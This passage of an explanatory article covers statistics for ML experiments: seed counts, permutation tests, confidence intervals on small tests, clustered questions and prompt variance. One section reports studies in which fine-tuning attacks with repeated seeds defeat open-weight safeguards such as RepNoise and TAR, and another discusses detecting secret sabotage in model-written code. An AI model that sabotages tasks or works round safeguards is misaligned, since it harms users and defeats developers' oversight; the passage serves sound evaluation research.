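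A quick experiment may not need this standard. The repeat in the earlier calculation tested only for gains, with a 10% false positive rate and 80% power. At those rates, the factor of 16 falls to 9 and the correction falls to 0.4 of a run.

| True gain, with an SD of 3 | Runs per version at 5%, either direction | Runs per version at 10%, gains only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3 | 2 |
| 6 points | 5 | 3 |
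| 3 points | 17 | 10 |
| 2 points | 37 | 21 |
| 1 point | 143 | 82 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so small gains soon require too many runs to test this way. With three runs of each version, the true effect has to be about three SDs, or 9 points here, for a test at the 5% level to have 80% power. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with 90% power, which raises the 16 in it to 21. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per version for their largest effect and about 40 for one of 3.2 points, both beyond their budget. The formula is standard in statistics, and researchers in deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where results are also hard to reproduce, use it to choose the number of seeds.

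The effect in the formula should be the smallest one that would change her decision, not the gain she saw. If she enters the observed 6 points and the true effect is 3, she will plan five runs when she needs 17.

A team that tests many changes against one baseline can run the baseline ten times and reuse those runs in every comparison, provided nothing else in the setup has changed. With unequal numbers of runs, the standard error of the difference in means is SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), so three new runs compared with ten old ones give nearly the same precision as five of each. But if the ten baseline runs happen to score low, every change will look better than it is.

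### When every new run beats every old one

She could also use a simpler test that doesn't require an SD. Suppose she trains three models with the old recipe and three with the new one, and every new model scores higher than every old one. If the change did nothing, any three of the six runs would be equally likely to be the top three. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, so the chance that the top three would all be new is 1 in 20.

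If two versions perform equally well, the chance that every run of the new one outscores every run of the old one is 1 in 6 with two runs of each, 1 in 70 with four, and 1 in 252 with five. Two runs per version therefore cannot give strong evidence by this test, however far apart the scores are.

The two versions don't need the same number of runs. In the running example, the new version's 76 beats all five runs of the old version, which would happen by chance 1 time in 6. If a second new run also scored above 73, the chance would be 1 in 21. She has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the two groups separate makes a chance separation more likely. Since the 76 is what caught her attention, further runs of the new version would be fairer evidence without it. Three such runs would all beat the five old ones by chance 1 time in 56.

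Checking for complete separation is almost as sensitive as a t-test, the standard comparison of two means. With three runs of each version, an SD of 3 and a true gain of 6 points, the groups separate completely about 62% of the time, while a t-test with the same false positive rate detects the gain about 64% of the time. For a true gain of 3 points, the groups separate only about 26% of the time, so a change may have helped even if the scores overlap.

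*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a study of grammatical preferences, shows a very clear separation between two groups of training runs. Five copies of GPT-2, a small language model, received training meant to strengthen one preference, and five received control training. The preference changed by 0.66 to 0.84 in the first group and by −0.02 to 0.06 in the second. If the two kinds of training had the same effect, the chance of all five copies in the first group scoring above all five controls would be 1 in 252. That figure understates how clear the separation is, because the test uses only the order of the scores and not the size of the gap.

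When the groups overlap, a permutation test extends the same idea. The researcher tries every way of dividing the runs into two groups of the same sizes and counts how often the difference in means is at least as large as the one she saw. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this test to find support for their 6.3-point effect, which came from comparing one model trained only on reasoning examples with another that also had a second phase of training on ordinary conversation. Over the whole project, they had trained six models the first way, which averaged 73.6, and nine the second way, which averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only models scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. Only about 4 of the 5,005 ways to divide the 15 runs give a difference in means that large, so the p-value is 0.0008.

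The test treats the 15 runs as interchangeable apart from the recipe, but they came from different stages of the project and used different versions of the training data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only runs that shared a data version, just 16 divisions were possible. The actual division ranked second, for a p-value of 0.125. They regard this result as supportive but say that only a new experiment, balanced across data versions, would settle the matter.

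### When the average describes no actual run

The three Greek scores look more like two good runs and one failure than like scatter around an average. Kirouane and Petrocheilos read them that way, and suggest that roughly one run in three scores about 8 points low. Three runs are far too few to confirm that rate, but the possibility that some runs fail changes how a researcher should summarize her results.

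Suppose a researcher's new training recipe scores 78 in four runs out of five and 38 in the fifth. Its mean is 70, the same as the old recipe's, but no run scores near 70. If she can identify a failed run by testing the model on a separate set of questions, and can then train again, the new recipe gives her an 8-point gain for a little more computing. If she has to use the model from the first run, she takes a one-in-five chance of getting a much worse one. She should report all the scores, the share of runs that failed and the average of the rest. She should decide what counts as a failure before she sees the results, or she will be tempted to throw out every disappointing score.

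A few runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time, and a researcher would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After three successes in three runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

The results of a training method can vary much more between runs on one task than on another. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that trains an image to serve as part of the prompt. With three seeds per task, the SD of its accuracy was between 1.7 and 3.1 points on four tasks. On a fifth task, the runs ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, with an SD of 7.4 points, although they all started from the same image. Two other ways of adapting the same model varied by no more than 1.6 points on that task. An SD borrowed from the other tasks or the other methods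 would therefore have been far too low.

### Why some studies find so little variation

Other recent studies found much smaller differences between seeds. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for one of its baselines, over three runs on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the *LODESTAR* experiments, the new method beat the baseline on all five datasets in each of the three runs, and its average gain of 0.019 was about 3.5 times the standard deviation between seeds. With variation this small, three runs are enough to support a modest gain.

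Some SDs are small because the seed changed only part of the training process. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% for three runs of the last stage of training, all starting from the same model. The paper notes that these figures leave out any variation from the earlier stages. The original run scored highest, so reporting it alone would have slightly overstated the accuracy.

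In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source contributes to the variation between training runs. On five tasks in image recognition, language and biology, they trained each model 200 times for each source of variation while holding the others fixed. Drawing a different sample of training data had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Changing the data order and searching for good settings, such as the learning rate, each produced about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation was similar in size to the improvements researchers had been publishing on two well-known benchmarks. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many of these sources as possible in each run, instead of only the initial weights.

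Part of the variation between runs depends on which images are in the test set rather than on real differences in quality. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and checked whether the models that did best on one half also did better on the other. After long training, the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so picking the seed with the best score would have gained almost nothing. The models were almost equally good but made their mistakes on different images. He estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of images would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, compared with 0.15 on the actual test set.

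The same could be true in the running example. Suppose the old recipe always produces a model that gets the same 52 questions right and the same 12 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 36 right, depending on the seed. The average score is then 70 and the SD is 3, as in the five runs, even though no seed produces a better model than any other. A longer test would reduce this part of the SD without any extra training.

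Jordan did find real differences between seeds in some cases. After only 4 passes through the data, he estimated that the SD between runs would be 0.52 points on unlimited images, against 0.56 on the test set, so almost all the variation was real. He also found real differences when fine-tuning BERT-Large, an earlier language model known for unstable training. Quick experiments often use short training and small datasets, so they may resemble these cases more than the long training runs.

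### Seeds in safety research

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In every case the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more harmful requests than the originals, so that result doesn't depend on the seed. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned versions of Llama, one of the two models, were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

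Emergent misalignment is a more contested case, in which models that learn one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and one on secure code, then compared the answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Two models showed a significant difference with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, so an experiment using only the first seed would have found no significant effect.

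Counting how many seeds are "significant" is a poor way to summarize such results. The test for a single seed accounts for variation between the trained models' answers, but not for variation between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein list the differences from both seeds for each of the five models that showed an effect, and pooling those pairs gives a seed-to-seed SD of about 0.66. With that SD, the average of two seeds must be at least 1.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Llama-3.1-70B averages 1.5, which is significant, although they class its effect as inconsistent. Qwen3-235B, one of the two models they call consistent, averages 1.1 and narrowly misses the threshold. The pooled SD is rough, because it leaves out seven models and assumes that the other five vary equally. Still, two seeds aren't enough to tell reliably which models develop the problem.

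These experiments are also fragile in ways that no number of new seeds would reveal. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

The average over seeds is the wrong measure for safeguards against deliberate misuse. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so some researchers have tried to build in protections that survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these, including RepNoise, which scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.

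Qi and colleagues used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training data. They ran the attack five times with different seeds. The original result fell within the range they observed, and they reproduced it when they turned the shuffling off. But at two of the learning rates they tried, the most successful of the five attacks made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. The second safeguard, TAR, also failed when they reran attacks from its own evaluation with new seeds.

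An attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a developer who tests the safeguard once will see it hold 70% of the time, but an attacker with five attempts will break it 83% of the time. A developer should therefore run the attack many times and report the worst outcome and the share of attacks that succeed. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which reviews 15 such safeguards, notes that attackers also control how long they train. A safeguard that survives a short attack with every seed may still fail if the attacker keeps training.

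## Putting error bars on a small test set

Repeating the training does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions, but the researcher can estimate that error from the answers she already has.

### The error bar on one score

Suppose a model passes a randomly drawn question with probability p. Give the question a score of 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails, so that the average score is p. The squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent questions add up, so the number passed out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). The share passed is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error:

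SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

Nobody knows p, so researchers use the observed score in its place. For the old version, which passed 70 of 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score.

| Questions | Standard error at a score of 70% | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 57.3 to 82.7% | 56.2 to 80.9% |
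| 100 | 4.6 points | 61.0 to 79.0% | 60.4 to 78.1% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 64.8 to 75.2% | 64.6 to 74.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67.2 to 72.8% | 67.1 to 72.8% |

The last column uses a formula, explained below, that works better on small tests. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions.

Published charts often make scores look more precise than they are. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that when AI companies draw error bars, the bars nearly always extend one standard error to each side. Such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume that it almost always does. If two of these bars are equally long and just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16. For two 95% intervals it is about 0.006, so 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.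 Both p-values assume that the two scores are independent, which they aren't when both models answer the same questions.

### Comparing two versions on the same questions

If the old and new versions had each answered a separate random set of 100 questions, the standard error of the six-point gain would be √(4.6² + 4.3²), or 6.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −6 to +18.

But they answered the same questions, and most of the difficulty is shared. Suppose the results break down like this:

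| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 64 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 18 |

The 82 questions on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the gap. In a paired comparison, the researcher subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question. Let dᵢ be the difference on question i and d̄ the average difference over all n questions. Miller gives the standard error as

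SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here d is +1 on 12 questions, −1 on 6 and 0 on the rest, so the standard error is 4.2 points and the interval runs from about −2 to +14. (The standard error matches the one from an SD of 3 points between training runs only by coincidence.) With separate sets of questions, she would need about 220 per version to get the same precision.

She can also calculate the paired standard error from the standard errors of the two scores, SE_A and SE_B, and the correlation r between the models' scores across questions:

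SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example, r is 0.55. Because the same questions are hard for most models, Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that developers publish the paired standard errors and correlations whenever they compare models.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer than a bell-curve formula. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Eighteen tosses split 12 to 6 or more unevenly about 24% of the time, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.24, while the bell-curve formula gives 0.16. The new version would have to win at least 14 of the 18 for the exact p-value to fall below 0.05.

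The same six-point gain could have been much stronger evidence. If the new version had won six questions and lost none, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03. She can't tell these cases apart from the two totals, so she should save the result for every question.

### Where the usual formula breaks down

If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests on a test, the usual standard error is √(1 × 0/50), which is zero. The 95% confidence interval then has no width, which would mean that 50 questions had proved the model always refuses. If it refuses 49, the interval runs from 94% to 102%.

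Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals miss the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly from 0 to 100%, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for each rate, and repeated this five times. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the model's answers, also did poorly. It gives a perfect score an error of zero, because resampling 50 passes always produces 50 passes.

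Much of the shortfall comes from scores near 0 or 100%. With 100 questions and a true pass rate of 70%, the usual interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time, so the researcher in the example could safely use it for a single score. If the true pass rate is 95%, the interval contains it only 88% of the time. Safety tests often produce scores near 0 or 100% because developers want dangerous behavior to be rare.

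Wilson's interval, published in 1927, avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed score. It keeps every rate whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 of its own standard errors. With p̂ for the observed share and z for 1.96, the limits are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 49 refusals out of 50, this gives 89.5% to 99.6%.

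A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the true rate and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, then after c passes and f failures the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + f, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or Wilson's method for a single score, and both take a few lines of code. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

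For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried was too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the correlation between the two versions' results. Their simulations partly favor the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. They therefore also simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

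Bowyer and colleagues reject the bell-curve formulas that Miller recommends, but only for small tests. They accept the formulas for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller intends them for tests with many questions.

### Behaviors that never appear

Suppose the researcher is looking for something rarer than a failed refusal, such as secret sabotage in the code a model writes. She runs 50 trials and sees none. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 50 trials, that chance is 5% when r is 5.8%, so she can rule out rates above about 6% at the 95% level. But a model that sabotages one task in 20 would still pass her test about 8% of the time.

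For more than a few dozen trials, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. That gives 3% for 100 trials, 1% for 300 and 0.3% for 1,000. To show that a behavior occurs less than once in 1,000 trials, she would need about 3,000 trials with no cases. These limits are one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher, at 7.1% for 50 trials.

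Small counts also make it hard to show that a rare behavior has become rarer. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 5 of 50 prompts and the new version on none of the same 50. The rate has dropped from 10% to zero, but the exact paired p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, because the test uses only the five prompts on which the versions differ.

The trials have to be independent samples of the situations she cares about. Running one prompt 50 times without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that prompt but gives little evidence about other prompts.

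### Questions that come in groups

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or the same request in several wordings. A model that fails one of them will probably fail the others, so 100 such questions carry less information than 100 unrelated ones. Miller therefore uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If sᵢ꜀ is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average over all n questions, then

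SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ꜀ ( Σᵢ (sᵢ꜀ − s̄) )² ]

The inner sum adds up the deviations within each group, and the total is then squared. If the scores in a group are all above average or all below it, their deviations add up and the standard error grows, but if the questions are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel. A paired comparison uses the differences between the two models' scores in place of the scores themselves.

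On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% higher than the ordinary one.

She can plan a test with a simpler formula from survey research. If each group has m questions, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups. If the 100 safety questions were 20 requests in five wordings each, with ρ at 0.5, the variance would triple and the standard error of a single score would rise from 4.6 to 7.9 points.

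*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of grouping on real results. Qiu had a small mathematics model solve GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with new names and numbers, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, varying how many templates the problems came from.

| How the 100 problems were drawn | SD of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
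|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 2 from each of 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 5 from each of 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 from each of 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four cases, so a researcher could not have told from the error bars that half of them were wrong.

Clustered methods need many groups to work well. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole templates, coverage with 10 templates rose only from 51% to 85%, because 10 templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. It worked better to estimate ρ from other templates and widen the ordinary intervals by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the three grouped designs. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage on small tests,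 and that only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each group was reliable.

Grouping isn't always this harmful. Qiu found that on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, differences between projects accounted for only about 3% of the variation for a typical system. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects raised the SD by 25%, which made them about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random. The public results of 10 earlier systems were enough to predict that increase for a typical new system.

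### Several answers to each question

A model that samples its answers at random may pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller writes the score on question i as xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless attempts and εᵢ is the luck of a single attempt, with variance σᵢ². If the model answers each of n questions K times and the researcher averages its answers to each question, then

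SE² = [ Var(x) + E(σ²)/K ] / n

Var(x) is the variance of x from question to question, and E(σ²) is the average of σᵢ² over the questions. Extra answers per question shrink only the second term. If the questions' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6, so two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, while four times as many questions would cut it by three-quarters.

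With four answers to each of 100 questions, the researcher should average the scores for each question and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. In this example, that gives the correct standard error of 3.5 points, whereas counting the answers as 400 independent results would give 2.5.

If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, she can remove sampling noise by using the probability it gives to the correct token as the score. Setting the temperature to zero also makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. It changes the model's behavior, turning a question the model passes 60% of the time into one it always passes. In the example with evenly spread pass rates on true-or-false questions, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of one sampled answer per question,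 so she gains no precision and can no longer improve it by averaging repeated answers to each question.

### Gains that vanished on tiny mathematics tests

In 2025, many researchers used reinforcement learning to improve small models' mathematical reasoning. They often measured progress on AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, and on AMC, with 40 questions in the set they used. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine such models with 20 sampling seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They did not retrain the models, so the seeds changed only the sampled answers.

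They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure is probably a gap between high and low scores, because randomly sampling answers to AIME's 30 fixed questions, each worth 3.3 points, can't produce an SD above 9.1 points. But even the smaller SDs in their final results are large compared with the gains researchers were reporting.

They then retested published models under the same conditions, with settings tuned for each model and ten sampling seeds on the small tests. Other groups had built several of these models by applying further reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The table shows average scores in percent, with the SD across sampling seeds.

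| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. With an SD of 4.8 points, two single evaluations of the unchanged starting model would have a 5% chance of differing by more than 13 points. DeepScaleR's gain held up on both years of AIME and on the other tests.

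Some gains from reinforcement learning were much larger than the noise. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a basic mathematics model's score on the 500-question MATH500 test from 51.7% to 73.5%. Models trained on written examples of reasoning also improved consistently.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten sampling seeds on tests this small. Extra seeds make the average more precise for these 30 questions, but they don't reduce the Var(x) term in Miller's formula. If a training method's true gain varies across questions with an SD of 20 points, sampling only 30 questions adds a standard error of 3.7 points, however many seeds the researcher uses.

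The same caution applies to one of their own conclusions. They suggest that FastCuRL overfitted to older tests, because its gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. The averages in the table show gains of 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. The sampling of answers alone gives this 2.9-point difference a standard error of 2.9 points, so it is weak evidence of overfitting.

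### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions in a paired comparison:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the smallest true difference the researcher wants to detect. As in the formula for the number of runs, z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84 for a two-sided false positive rate (α) of 5% and 80% power (1 − β). The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores. For models A and B, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances due to randomness in a single answer, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question.

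When questions are pass-or-fail and each model answers each question once, the second bracket equals the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus δ². That share is 0.18 in the running example, so to detect a six-point gain she would need 7.85 × (0.18 − 0.06²)/0.06², or about 385 questions. A three-point gain would take about 1,560.

In a worked example, Miller sets ω² to 1/9 and finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake. He assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives an ω² of 1/12 and about 727 questions. An ω² of 1/9 would fit a correlation of one-third. His advice is still reasonable, because the example leaves out the random variation in a model's answer to each question, which would raise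 the number well above 1,000.

Researchers often save time by cutting a large test down to 1,000 questions, or even 300. The table shows the smallest true gain over a 70% score that tests of these sizes can detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

| Questions | Different questions for each version | Same questions, 18% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 points | 11 points |
| 300 | 10 points | 7 points |
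| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 3,000 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |

So 300 questions are not quite enough to detect the six-point gain in the running example, even with pairing. But a first screen that looks only for gains and accepts a 10% false positive rate can detect a gain of about 5 points with 300 questions, or about 3 points with 1,000. Neither size is enough to detect a one-point gain unless the two versions disagree on very few questions.

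A test of 300 questions is more useful for finding a trend across several models than for comparing two. Suppose a researcher tests five sizes of model, each on a separate set of 300 questions, and the true score rises by 3 points from each size to the next. The gap between neighboring sizes has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so no single step would be easy to distinguish from noise. But a line fitted through all five scores has a slope of 3 points per step with a standard error of only 0.8.

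The rule also assumes that the questions are unrelated. If the 300 questions came from 30 templates and ρ were 0.74, as Qiu estimated for the mathematics problems, they would give about as much information as 39 unrelated questions.

### What happens if she trains again

None of these error bars allows for retraining, so even a million questions could only show which of these two trained models is better.

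The 18 disagreements in the running example may come entirely from the seeds. Two runs of the same recipe would disagree on 18 questions on average in the earlier example, where the seed decided the result on 36 of the 100 questions. If seeds only change which questions a model fails, the paired standard error already includes their effect and stays at about 4.2 points. If the run-to-run SD of 3 points instead reflects real differences in quality between seeds, the standard error rises to √(4.2² + 3² + 3²), or about 6.0 points, with one 3² term for each run. The 95% interval for the gain would then run from about −6 to +18, the same as if the two versions had answered different questions.

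## Finding out whether seeds, questions or prompts matter most

The standard error of 6.0 points in the running example accounts for variation across training seeds and questions, but it treats the prompt as fixed. If the new recipe helps more with some wordings than with others, the six-point gain also depends on the prompt the researcher happened to write. She should find out whether seeds, questions or prompts contribute the most error before she does more runs.

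### Adding up the errors

Suppose she trains S models with each recipe, each with a fresh seed, and gives all of them the same Q questions in P different wordings. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

SE² = 2 × (run-to-run SD)²/S + (question SD)²/Q + (prompt SD)²/P

The run-to-run SD of 3 points counts twice because each version has its own seeds. The question SD is the SD of the paired difference across questions. In the example it is 42 points, which gave the paired standard error of 4.2 points for 100 questions. The prompt SD is how much the true gain varies across prompts, and the figure of 3 points is a guess for now. A prompt that lowers both versions' scores by 10 points adds nothing to this term because the gain stays the same.

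| Runs per version | Questions | Prompts | Seed term | Question term | Prompt term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 18 | 17.6 | 9 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 18 | 1.8 | 9 | 5.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 18 | 17.6 | 2.3 | 6.2 points |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 17.6 | 9 | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 400 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 points |

Using ten times as many questions reduces the standard error by only a fifth, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 5.2 points. The plan in the last row uses far fewer questions and nearly halves the standard error. Under that plan, a true gain of 6 points would still be only 1.7 standard errors above zero.

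Extra prompts add almost no work. She can split the 400 questions evenly among the four wordings, 100 to each, so that each model answers each question once. This reduces the prompt term as much as having every model answer every question in every wording. For each version, the last row then needs two more training runs than the second row, and 1,200 answers instead of 1,000.

### Spending a fixed budget

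Starting from the first row, a second run of each version would reduce the total variance by 9, another 100 questions would reduce it by 8.8, and a second prompt would reduce it by 4.5. She can divide each reduction by the hours needed to get it, add whichever gives the largest reduction per hour, and then recalculate, because each further addition of the same kind reduces the variance by less.

Suppose she has 12 hours of computing time. Training a pair of models, one with each recipe, takes two hours, and asking the pair 1,000 questions takes one hour. She divides the questions among four prompts.

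| Runs per version | Hours left for testing | Questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.5 points |
| 2 | 8 | 4,000 | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 2 | 400 | 3.2 points |

Four runs are best, but three or five are nearly as precise (within 10%), so she can plan well without exact figures. Using only one prompt would be a much bigger mistake, because it would raise the standard error of the four-run plan from 2.9 to 3.9 points.

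In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing tested this kind of planning on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He compared three ways of allocating the same number of model calls: asking each question three times, asking as many different questions as possible, and dividing the calls according to variances estimated from a 30-question pilot. The pilot-based plan added new questions until none were left, then added prompts. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the pilot-based plan. Asking as many different questions as possible did well until the questions ran out. After that, its error stayed the same, while the pilot-based plan's error fell to about half that level.

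She can also look for a better test instead of a longer one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how often small models rank training datasets in the same order as larger, billion-parameter models. For each test, they measured the signal, which is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and the noise, which is how much one model's score varied over its last few checkpoints (versions saved during training). The ratio of signal to noise predicted fairly well which tests gave reliable rankings, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither figure did so alone. Some subsets with fewer than half of a test's questions had a higher ratio than the whole test and gave more reliable rankings.

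### One prompt or prompts in general

The prompt term belongs in the calculation only if the researcher's claim covers prompts she hasn't tried. If her company will always use the model with one fixed set of instructions, she should test it with those instructions and leave the term out. The standard error for the first row of the table is then 6.0 points instead of 6.7. But if she claims that the recipe makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably, she needs the term, because other people will use the recipe with other wordings. She can't estimate how much the wording matters from a test with one prompt.

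The same distinction applies to questions. In Wang's example, a driving test has a published list of questions and only the score on that list matters, so the choice of questions adds no error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general.

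To estimate the effect of prompts in general, she needs several wordings of the same task. Messing requires all of them to keep the content, answer format and scoring the same. In his MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts that met this requirement, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of the answers were too long and got cut off. If he had included that prompt and marked those answers wrong, wording's share of the variance would have been 70%. A researcher who saw only the 70% might mistake the effect of one broken prompt for extreme sensitivity to wording.

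### When the errors overlap

Changing the seed or prompt often changes which questions a model fails, as well as its overall score. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that a seed or prompt moves the score by the same amount on every set of questions. The full formula adds terms for combinations of questions, seeds and prompts. For example, it divides the variance from particular pairings of question and seed by Q × S, so adding questions or seeds reduces that term.

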